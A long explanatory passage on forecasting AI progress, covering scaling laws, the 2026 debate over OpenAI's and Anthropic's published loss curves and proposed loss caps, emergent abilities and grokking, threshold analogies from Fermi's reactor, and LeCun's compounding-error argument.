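Training a model takes computing power roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) it reads, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a large model that reads a little text and a smaller one that reads more. Kaplan's team concluded that most of any additional computing power should go into making the model larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion.

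| Advice for 1,000 times the computing power | Growth in model size | Growth in text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 32 times | 32 times |

OpenAI's GPT-3, published a few months after Kaplan's paper, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per weight, the same computing power would have produced a better model with about 50 billion weights and a trillion tokens. DeepMind tested its rule by comparing two of its models. The older one, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights, was trained on nearly five times as much text and used about the same computing power. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60 percent.

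Hoffmann's team and Kaplan's team ran similar experiments but gave very different advice. Hoffmann's team attributed this to the learning rate, which sets how far a model adjusts after each batch of text. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and Kaplan's team had not matched that schedule to the length of each run. In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song instead attributed the difference to the weights that turn words into numbers, which Kaplan's team had left out of its count. These weights make up a larger share of small models than of big ones, so leaving them out made model size appear to grow faster than it did. The same year, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then eliminated it by correcting three details, including training settings that suited some model sizes better than others. They found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

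Kaplan's team chose a good functional form but got a parameter wrong. The details that misled them mattered most in small models, and extrapolation carried the error up to models a hundred times larger. Hoffmann's corrected rule also has limits, because it minimises the computing power used in training and ignores the computing power needed to run the model afterwards. Meta trained the smallest of its Llama 3 models, with 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times what Hoffmann's rule recommends, because a small model takes less computing power to run.

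### A floor under the loss

The two teams also used different equations for the loss itself. Kaplan's is a pure power law, which heads towards zero, although the paper acknowledged that the trend would have to level off first. Hoffmann's has a floor, E, which stands for the part of the text that no model could predict:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind modelled loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the floor, and A, B, α and β are constants. If a developer keeps N and D in balance, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is the computing power used in training. The team estimated E at 1.69 for its text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI later reconstructed the data from the paper's charts and estimated 1.82. They also noted that margins of error as narrow as those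 Hoffmann's team reported would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and that the team had probably done fewer than 500.

If a model has a loss of 2.0, the computing power needed to cut it by 10 percent, to 1.8, depends heavily on the floor, the loss that would remain however much computing power was used.

| Assumed form | Extra computing power needed |
|---|---|
| Pure power law, exponent 0.05 | 8 times |
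| Power law above a floor of 1.69 | About 1,000 times |
| Power law above a floor of 1.82 | No amount is enough |

Forecasting loss requires estimating this floor, just as fitting a logistic curve requires estimating its ceiling, and the floor is hard to estimate from data far above it.

### Where the power law might come from

Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma proposed a geometrical explanation in 2020. If a model learns from D examples scattered over a surface with d dimensions, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that joins its examples with straight pieces makes an error proportional to the square of the gap, so its squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the gap, or D^(−4/d). They argued that the same exponent should hold for predicting text. The measured exponent of 0.095 would then mean that text has about 42 dimensions. In small artificial problems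 where they could set d, the exponents were roughly as expected.

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT proposed a second explanation, in which a model learns many separate skills in order of how often they are useful. They assume that the k-th most useful skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), much as a few words in a language are far more common than the rest. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the others, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to n^(−α). If n grows in proportion to the model's size, the loss falls as a power law in size with exponent α. The model can therefore learn each skill abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly.

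A third line of work solves simplified networks exactly. Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully did this in 2022 and obtained a power law when the strengths of the patterns in the data also follow a power law.

None of these explanations is settled. All three explain exponents that experiments had already measured, and the last two derive a power law by assuming one in the first place, so they leave open why text would have that structure. Unlike a decay constant in physics, a language model's exponent can't be measured independently of the curve. The exponent also isn't a constant of nature, since Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that image classifiers trained on carefully chosen examples improve faster than the usual power law in the amount of data.

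### Diminishing returns depend on the units

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post called *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He presented this as good news because spending more would keep bringing predictable gains. The scaling laws offer some support for the logarithmic relationship. With an exponent as small as 0.05, C^(−0.05), where C is computing power, is close to 1 − 0.05 ln C over a moderate range, so each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about the same amount. If intelligence rises in step with falling loss, it rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power.

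Ord sees the same relation as a failing. In *The Scaling Paradox* he argues that needing exponentially more resources for each visible improvement is typical of brute force, such as trying every possible solution in turn. In any other field, he writes, we would take it as proof that an approach was going badly. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, where Ord discussed his essays with readers, sums up his view as "extremely poor returns to scale".

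Altman and Ord agree on the equation but disagree about what to count as output, which is an open choice. The next table applies the pure power law to a model with a loss of 2.0. The last column gives the probability the model assigns to a typical ten-token passage, which is e^(−10L) for a loss of L.

| Computing power | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of a ten-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 7.4 | 1 in 485 million |
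| 10 | 1.78 | 5.9 | 1 in 55 million |
| 100 | 1.59 | 4.9 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 4.1 | 1 in 1.4 million |

A thousandfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 29 percent. The same improvement sounds much larger when described as making the right passage about 340 times as likely.

Until early 2025, METR's time horizons grew about as fast as training compute, so ten times the computing power went with roughly ten times the task length. Measured by task length, returns did not diminish, although better algorithms account for part of the growth. On Nguyen and Fithian's scale, ability would still have grown only with the logarithm of computing power.

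Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on the value of each step. Altman argued in his post that the value to society of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, but no scaling law supports that claim. Rocket speed also rises only logarithmically with fuel, and people went faster for as long as somebody would pay for the fuel. Ord's complaint is therefore best read as a warning that budgets cannot support 70-fold growth in computing power per generation for long, whatever the exponent.

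### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about how the loss of leading models was changing. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed perplexity as a measure that rival developers could share. Under his plan, they would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

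The test text is OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training so that a model can't score well by memorising it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks another burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

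A forecaster who had seen this curve in December 2025 would have had good reason to call a plateau. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. After that, the loss dropped. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to the published series, excluding OpenAI's internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

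The forecast for Pachocki's next window depends heavily on the choice of line. A model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the recent pace, but in about two years and nine months at the older one. The recent, steeper line covers only about nine months, so it has much the same weakness as OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute, whose early pace did not last.

The curve also can't be used to test the scaling law, because its horizontal axis is the date. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that he would love to see the same plot against the number of training operations. If the exponent were 0.05 and nothing else had changed, reducing the prediction error from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken about 37 times GPT-4's computing power. Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that, according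 to the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is at most about five times Ord's figure for GPT-4. A scaling law describes a single training recipe, and a better recipe shifts the whole line, so better training methods may have supplied much of the gain.

Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. One possible reason is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* by measuring the loss of downloadable models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text. The three sets of results correlated strongly. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI could have changed its training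 mix more sharply in 2026 than the developers of those models did. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer cut the same file into 10 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model would have an 11 percent higher loss. At GPT-4's level that is a rise of 0.10, more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Failing to correct for this might hide progress after 2023, but it could explain the drop in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

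Even if the measurements are sound, people matched abilities to points on the curve only afterwards. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He seems to be right about the achievements that matter most, since the scaling laws gave no reason to expect new mathematics at a loss of 0.76 rather than 0.85 or 0.65. There are narrower exceptions. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also successfully predicted the model's pass rate on a set of short programming problems by extrapolating from small models. But that prediction relied on many smaller models' scores on the same test, and no such series of scores supports Pachocki's expectation for a loss of 0.70.

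### Equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now its chief science officer, had done most to make loss the standard measure with his 2020 paper. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss makes a poor limit. Pretraining is only the first stage of building a model, and the second, reinforcement learning, can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining loss.

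Faisal reports the figures that Kaplan used. He set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models and GPT-4o is not, which accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI found that the highest scores on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are therefore worth more than a year and a half of progress at the newer pace, with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

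A cap on loss at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. He also expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him as saying this may be "a more dangerous path". Companies can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the levels, because each measures loss on its own code.

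Ivanov estimated how much ability can change while loss stays the same. He fitted the Epoch index scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, as a linear function of release date and the underlying model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about 52 percent of that progress (95 percent interval 35 to 75) would have continued if loss had not changed.

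Ivanov infers that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result carries over to the leading closed models, which he thinks is far from certain. Past data may overstate how much a cap would slow progress, because the companies in his sample were free to improve both stages. Under a cap, they would have moved people and chips from the first stage to the second, as Kaplan expects. Companies could also game a cap. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

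A model with lower loss can be less accurate, even without a second stage of training. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent every time, so it gets them all right, and its loss is 0.51. The second gives the right answer 99 percent on 90 questions and 40 percent on the other ten. It gets ten wrong, but its loss is only 0.10, because loss also depends on how much probability a model gives the right answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for one class of language models. It shows that if such a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong at very low perplexity.

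The sharp drop in OpenAI's loss during 2026 should have been a good test of the link between loss and ability, because the link implies that ability would accelerate too. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, the loss broke from its trend but two indices of capability did not. On 5 December, in a note it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports, METR suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. If so, a forecast of ability needs at least two quantities besides loss, the effect of training after pretraining and the return on longer answers, and neither has a scaling law as well tested as the one for loss.

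## Phase transitions and thresholds

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some abilities seem to appear all at once. Researchers often call these jumps phase transitions, after the change from water to ice. If the comparison holds, forecasters can't predict some of the most important changes from the loss curve.

### What physicists mean by the term

A phase transition is a sharp change in the behaviour of a large system at a critical value of some control quantity, such as temperature. Water at normal pressure freezes at 0°C, and mercury loses all its electrical resistance below 4.2 degrees above absolute zero.

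A phase transition is sharp only in a large system, because the sharpness comes from the number of parts. A hundredth of a degree below freezing, ice is more stable than liquid water by only about a ten-thousandth of the thermal energy per molecule. If we ignore surface effects, a cluster of 1,000 molecules is then only 1.1 times as likely to be ice as liquid. In a cluster of a million molecules, still far too small to see, the odds in favour of ice are about 10⁴² to 1, because each extra molecule multiplies the odds.

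People also use the name for three other things, and each calls for a different kind of forecast.

| | Example | What changes | What a forecaster needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase transition | Water freezing | The whole system, more sharply the larger it is | The critical value |
| Steep S-curve | Digital cameras replacing film | The quantity itself, over a few years | The growth rate and the ceiling |
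| Pass mark on a smooth quantity | An exam mark rising from 49 to 51 | Only the result, from fail to pass | The smooth quantity and the pass mark |
| Self-sustaining reaction | An epidemic | Whether growth continues | How many further events each event causes |

Epidemics are a borderline case because the mathematics of an outbreak in a very large population closely resembles that of some phase transitions. In AI, the term "phase transition" usually has a looser meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, applies it to any qualitative shift, sudden or not.

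### Abilities that small models lacked

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. At those sizes, both did far better than chance.

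The Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a plateau can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM kept that design and also did no better than guessing at 62 billion parameters, but it beat chance at 540 billion.

However, the critical size depended on the model's training as well as the task. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, GPT-3 needed 175 billion weights to do clearly better than guessing, while the better-trained Chinchilla needed 70 billion. Wei and colleagues also noticed that on six of the tasks, small models' loss improved while their accuracy stayed near chance.

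### How the scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this hidden improvement explained most of the jumps. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and a test gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, the chance of credit is

p^L

In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss per token, and the answer is ten tokens long.

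| Model size | Loss per token | One token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

Accuracy on single tokens improves from the start, but accuracy on whole answers stays near zero for the first three model sizes and then climbs steeply. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because on 100 questions the model of size 10 would score exactly zero 97 percent of the time.

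Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. They gave four models of the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one that required an exact match. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

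The strict score is often the one that matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The jump in usefulness is then real, but a forecaster can predict it by tracking the underlying smooth quantity. In the table, the loss of the three smallest models is enough to predict the whole-answer accuracy of the three largest. This works only if the forecaster knows in advance which smooth quantity the task depends on and how many steps have to go right. Wei and colleagues had both loss and accuracy for their six tasks, but could not predict from the loss where accuracy would take off.

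### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Other researchers soon found jumps that remained under better scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Performance rose sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy or by either of two continuous scores. OpenAI later reported a similar link between a loss of about 0.76 and new results in mathematics. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored.

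*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggested an explanation that neither side had considered, which is that a sudden jump can reflect chance differences between training runs. Researchers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points on sums of numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to add the longer numbers and a group that had not. The groups stayed apart under a continuous score, so the jump from failure to success was real for each model. But the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, apart from a sudden start when models became large enough to learn the task at all.

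A single run at each size can therefore make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing one clean switch from failure to success, and the switch could appear at any of the four steps between sizes.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in larger models. They erased part of the top of a language model with half a billion weights and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, the runs split into two groups, and above 20 percent, all of them learned the format. A model three times the size learned it reliably at 10 percent. Some sudden gains on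 MMLU may therefore come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than from a sudden gain in knowledge.

The timing of abrupt gains is also random. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models of five sizes, with ten random starting points for each. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the models acquired the ability abruptly and at unpredictable moments in training, though larger models usually acquired it earlier. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. Copying the later attention patterns into a version of the same model saved just before the jump gave it most of the ability.

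These results show that some jumps are more than scoring artefacts, but not that they are phase transitions in the physicists' sense. Physicists can vary the temperature of samples of different sizes and check that the change gets sharper in larger ones. Most of the AI studies vary model size itself, so researchers cannot separately enlarge the system and repeat the test.

### Grokking and hidden progress

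A model can also improve suddenly long after it seems to have stopped learning. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders. One network answered its training examples almost perfectly within about 1,000 training steps, but did little better than chance on new examples until it had trained for hundreds of thousands more. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

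In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network of this kind had learned to add numbers. It turned them into rotations and added the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock. The researchers then measured how well this method alone would have done at each stage of training. It had improved steadily while the network's accuracy on new examples stayed low, and that accuracy jumped when the network lost the answers it had memorised. Boaz Barak and colleagues had found similar hidden progress in 2022, in networks learning which few digits of a long string determine an answer.

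Such measures could in principle give early warning of a new ability, but Nanda's team found theirs only by working out how the finished network did the task. A forecaster would need the measure before the ability appeared, and in a model that has learned many thousands of other things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that changes inside a model need not coincide with changes in its behaviour. Even a clear internal signal may therefore not show when people will notice a change.

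*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Snell and colleagues showing that further training can let smaller models draw on abilities they have but cannot normally use. If a test finds no sign of an ability in a small model, forecasters may therefore overestimate the model size at which that ability first appears.

### A formula for when a chatbot tips

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), the physicist Neil Johnson and his coauthor Huo derived a formula for the threshold at which a model switches from good output to bad. They called the formula exact, but it applies to a simplified version of a single attention head, the basic unit of a language model.

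A model represents words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The head averages the vectors of the words so far and chooses the next word whose vector matches the average best. Let P stand for the prompt, G for a good word and B for a bad one. If the head gives equal weight to the prompt and to each word it has produced, then after n good words the average points in the direction of P + nG. The bad word wins once n passes

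n* = P·(G − B) / G·(B − G)

The dots are dot products, which measure how well two vectors match. The top of the fraction is the good word's initial advantage, and the bottom is how much of that advantage each good word uses up. If the top is 3 and the bottom is 0.25, the output tips after 12 good words. If the bottom is negative, each good word makes another good word more likely, and the output never tips. Johnson and Huo's own formula also includes the unequal weights that attention gives to different words.

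This is a threshold on a smooth quantity. The advantage shrinks a little with each word, and the output flips when the advantage reaches zero. A model that chooses at random among likely words, as chatbots usually do, would switch less sharply, and *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) acknowledges that randomness can dominate when the two words are closely matched.

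Three follow-up papers extended the idea to models with many layers. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* gives an approximate formula and compares it with 18 model-prompt combinations. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) reports that the output tipped at exactly the fifth step for 40 of 50 random seeds, about one step from the prediction for attention alone. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) compares the theory with models of 124 million to 12 billion weights. GPT-3, released in 2020, was about 15 times larger than the biggest of these.

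The formula's strength is that it starts from a mechanism and uses quantities that can be measured inside the model before the output tips. But the user has to decide in advance which words count as good and bad, and harmful behaviour in a long conversation is rarely a matter of choosing one word over another. The derivation in the July 2026 paper also leaves out word order and reduces each layer to one attention head. The tests are encouraging for small models in controlled settings, but they provide little evidence yet about commercial chatbots.

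### How Fermi's team predicted a threshold

The nuclear chain reaction is a good example of a successful threshold forecast. A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it, releasing more neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

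Physicists first had to find out whether k could exceed 1. In early 1939 Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn exposed 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide to slow neutrons and counted the fast neutrons that came out. Their detector registered about 50 pulses a minute, but only 5 when a cadmium sheet shielded the uranium from the slow neutrons. They calculated that each fission released about two neutrons, though their paper, *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons with Uranium* (1939), called this "only a rough estimate". Enrico Fermi and two colleagues reached a consistent result by a different method.

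Two neutrons per fission did not guarantee a chain reaction, because impurities absorb some neutrons and others escape through the surface. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi's group began measuring k in July 1941, using stacks of uranium and graphite too small to sustain a reaction. From these they could calculate k for an infinitely large stack, from which no neutrons escape. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives this k as 1.067 for the uranium metal arrangement and 1.039 for the main oxide one. Because both values exceed 1 and larger stacks lose a smaller share of their neutrons, a large enough finite stack would reach a k of 1.

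The team could also tell they were nearing the threshold as they built the full-sized stack, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court in the autumn of 1942. Below the threshold, each stray neutron starts a chain of reactions that dies out after producing 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, or 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The neutron count therefore rises without limit as k approaches 1, and its reciprocal falls to zero.

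Every night the team placed a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile and measured its radioactivity the next morning. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius, R², by this activity, A. If k for an infinitely large pile had been exactly 1, the ratio would have stayed constant as the pile grew. Since k was higher, the ratio fell, and it would reach zero at the critical size. The last column below shows where a straight line through each measurement and the one above it would reach zero.

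| Layers built | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 390 | |
| 25 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 9.5 | 56 |

The early predictions of the critical size were about eight layers too low, which was the safer direction for an error, and they improved as the pile grew. The team built 57 layers, one more than the critical number. On 2 December 1942 they withdrew the cadmium strips that had been absorbing neutrons, and the reaction sustained itself. The neutron multiplication factor, k, was about 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled roughly every minute. Crossing the threshold did not by itself cause an explosion. The rise was slow enough to control by hand because k was so close to 1 and a small share of the neutrons are released late.

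Forecasts made before construction were less accurate. The U.S. government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. The design deliberately included a margin, and the small stacks had also given values of k that were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004, according to Fermi.

Werner Heisenberg's last reactor experiment in wartime Germany shows that a system can seem close to a threshold when crossing it would still take a lot more material. In April 1945 his team lowered 664 cubes of uranium into heavy water, and the number of neutrons outside the core rose 6.7-fold. He wrote in 1947 that a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have been enough for a chain reaction. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*,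 reconstructed the materials and calculated that k, which must reach 1 for a self-sustaining chain reaction, was 0.94. Although 0.94 is close to 1, reaching 1 would have taken about twice the uranium and more than twice the heavy water, which was more than Germany had.

### The critical mass argument for AI

People have compared thinking machines with nuclear piles since at least 1950, when Alan Turing asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical", so that one idea put into it would set off many more. The modern version is the feedback argument about AI research, in which progress keeps accelerating if r, the return on research effort, is above 1.

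The argument has the right structure for a threshold, and the feedback it describes is plausible. But it lacks a good measurement of r, because the estimates fall on both sides of 1. By contrast, Fermi's values for his uranium arrangements were off by less than half a percent, and all were above 1.

At low power, a pile's k also stays the same, because the reaction barely changes the materials and shape that determine it. But r may change as AI research goes on.

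Developers could still borrow Fermi's method by making a fixed improvement to their research tools at several levels of automation and recording the total extra progress that followed each time. If the feedback were nearing the threshold, that total would grow quickly and its reciprocal would approach zero. The reports on Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late 2026 each measured overall speed at one company, which is too little data to plot that reciprocal against automation.

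### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts studied the possibility of sudden AI progress by counting jumps in other technologies. For each new record, it calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the record represented. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, the record would represent 100 years of progress and be 95 years early.

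AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke it.

| | Ten years or more | A hundred years or more | A hundred years or more, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
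| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are upper bounds. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about four (8 percent) would pass AI Impacts' strictest test, compared with 32 percent in AI Impacts' sample.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the largest robust jumps. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a physical threshold. Explosives took about a thousand years to improve from about half the power of TNT per unit weight to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They depended on a critical mass, but also on a newly discovered source of energy and a huge increase in spending.

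Several of the other jumps happened when steady progress reached a threshold. Aircraft became faster year by year, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots did so in 1919, the record crossing speed roughly quadrupled. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, because a missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to reach another continent. Grace argues that someone who had watched rocket speeds rise faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted that jump.

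Each superconductor loses its electrical resistance sharply at its own critical temperature, which is a true phase transition. The highest known critical temperature also jumped in 1987, from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero, but that was because researchers had discovered a new family of materials, not because of a phase transition.

Whether a record counts as a jump can also depend on the assumed curve. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But naval ship sizes had been growing more like a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

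The two AI trends in the survey contain no jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012, was not ten years ahead of the trend from the previous two years. But at METR's original doubling time of seven months, ten years of progress amounts to 17 doublings, or growth of more than 100,000-fold in the length of tasks AI can do. A jump worth one year of progress would not show up in the survey, even though at the recent pace it would make task lengths about ten times longer.

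## Attenuation and compounding errors

Light passing through murky water loses the same fraction of its brightness with every metre, so hardly any reaches the bottom of a deep lake. Physicists call this attenuation. A popular argument for the limits of AI has the same form, with the chance of success shrinking by the same fraction at each step of a task.

### LeCun's argument

Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Researchers call such models autoregressive. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called them "doomed". He let e be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

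P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1 percent, the model completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about 0.004 percent of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun added that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He wants a redesigned system that predicts the consequences of possible actions and uses those predictions to plan.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In an interview that month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called this "a very strong assumption" but still concluded that answers drift exponentially away from the truth. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the argument in September 2025, with the assumption written on the slide.

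Even if the formula is exactly right, it limits the length of tasks AI can do only if the error rate per step, e, stops falling. A model has an even chance of success at about 0.7/e steps, so halving e doubles the length of task it can do. METR's time horizon for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 was under ten minutes, and by November 2026 the longest was 27 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, but by this formula the failure rate per minute of human work must have fallen more than a hundredfold.

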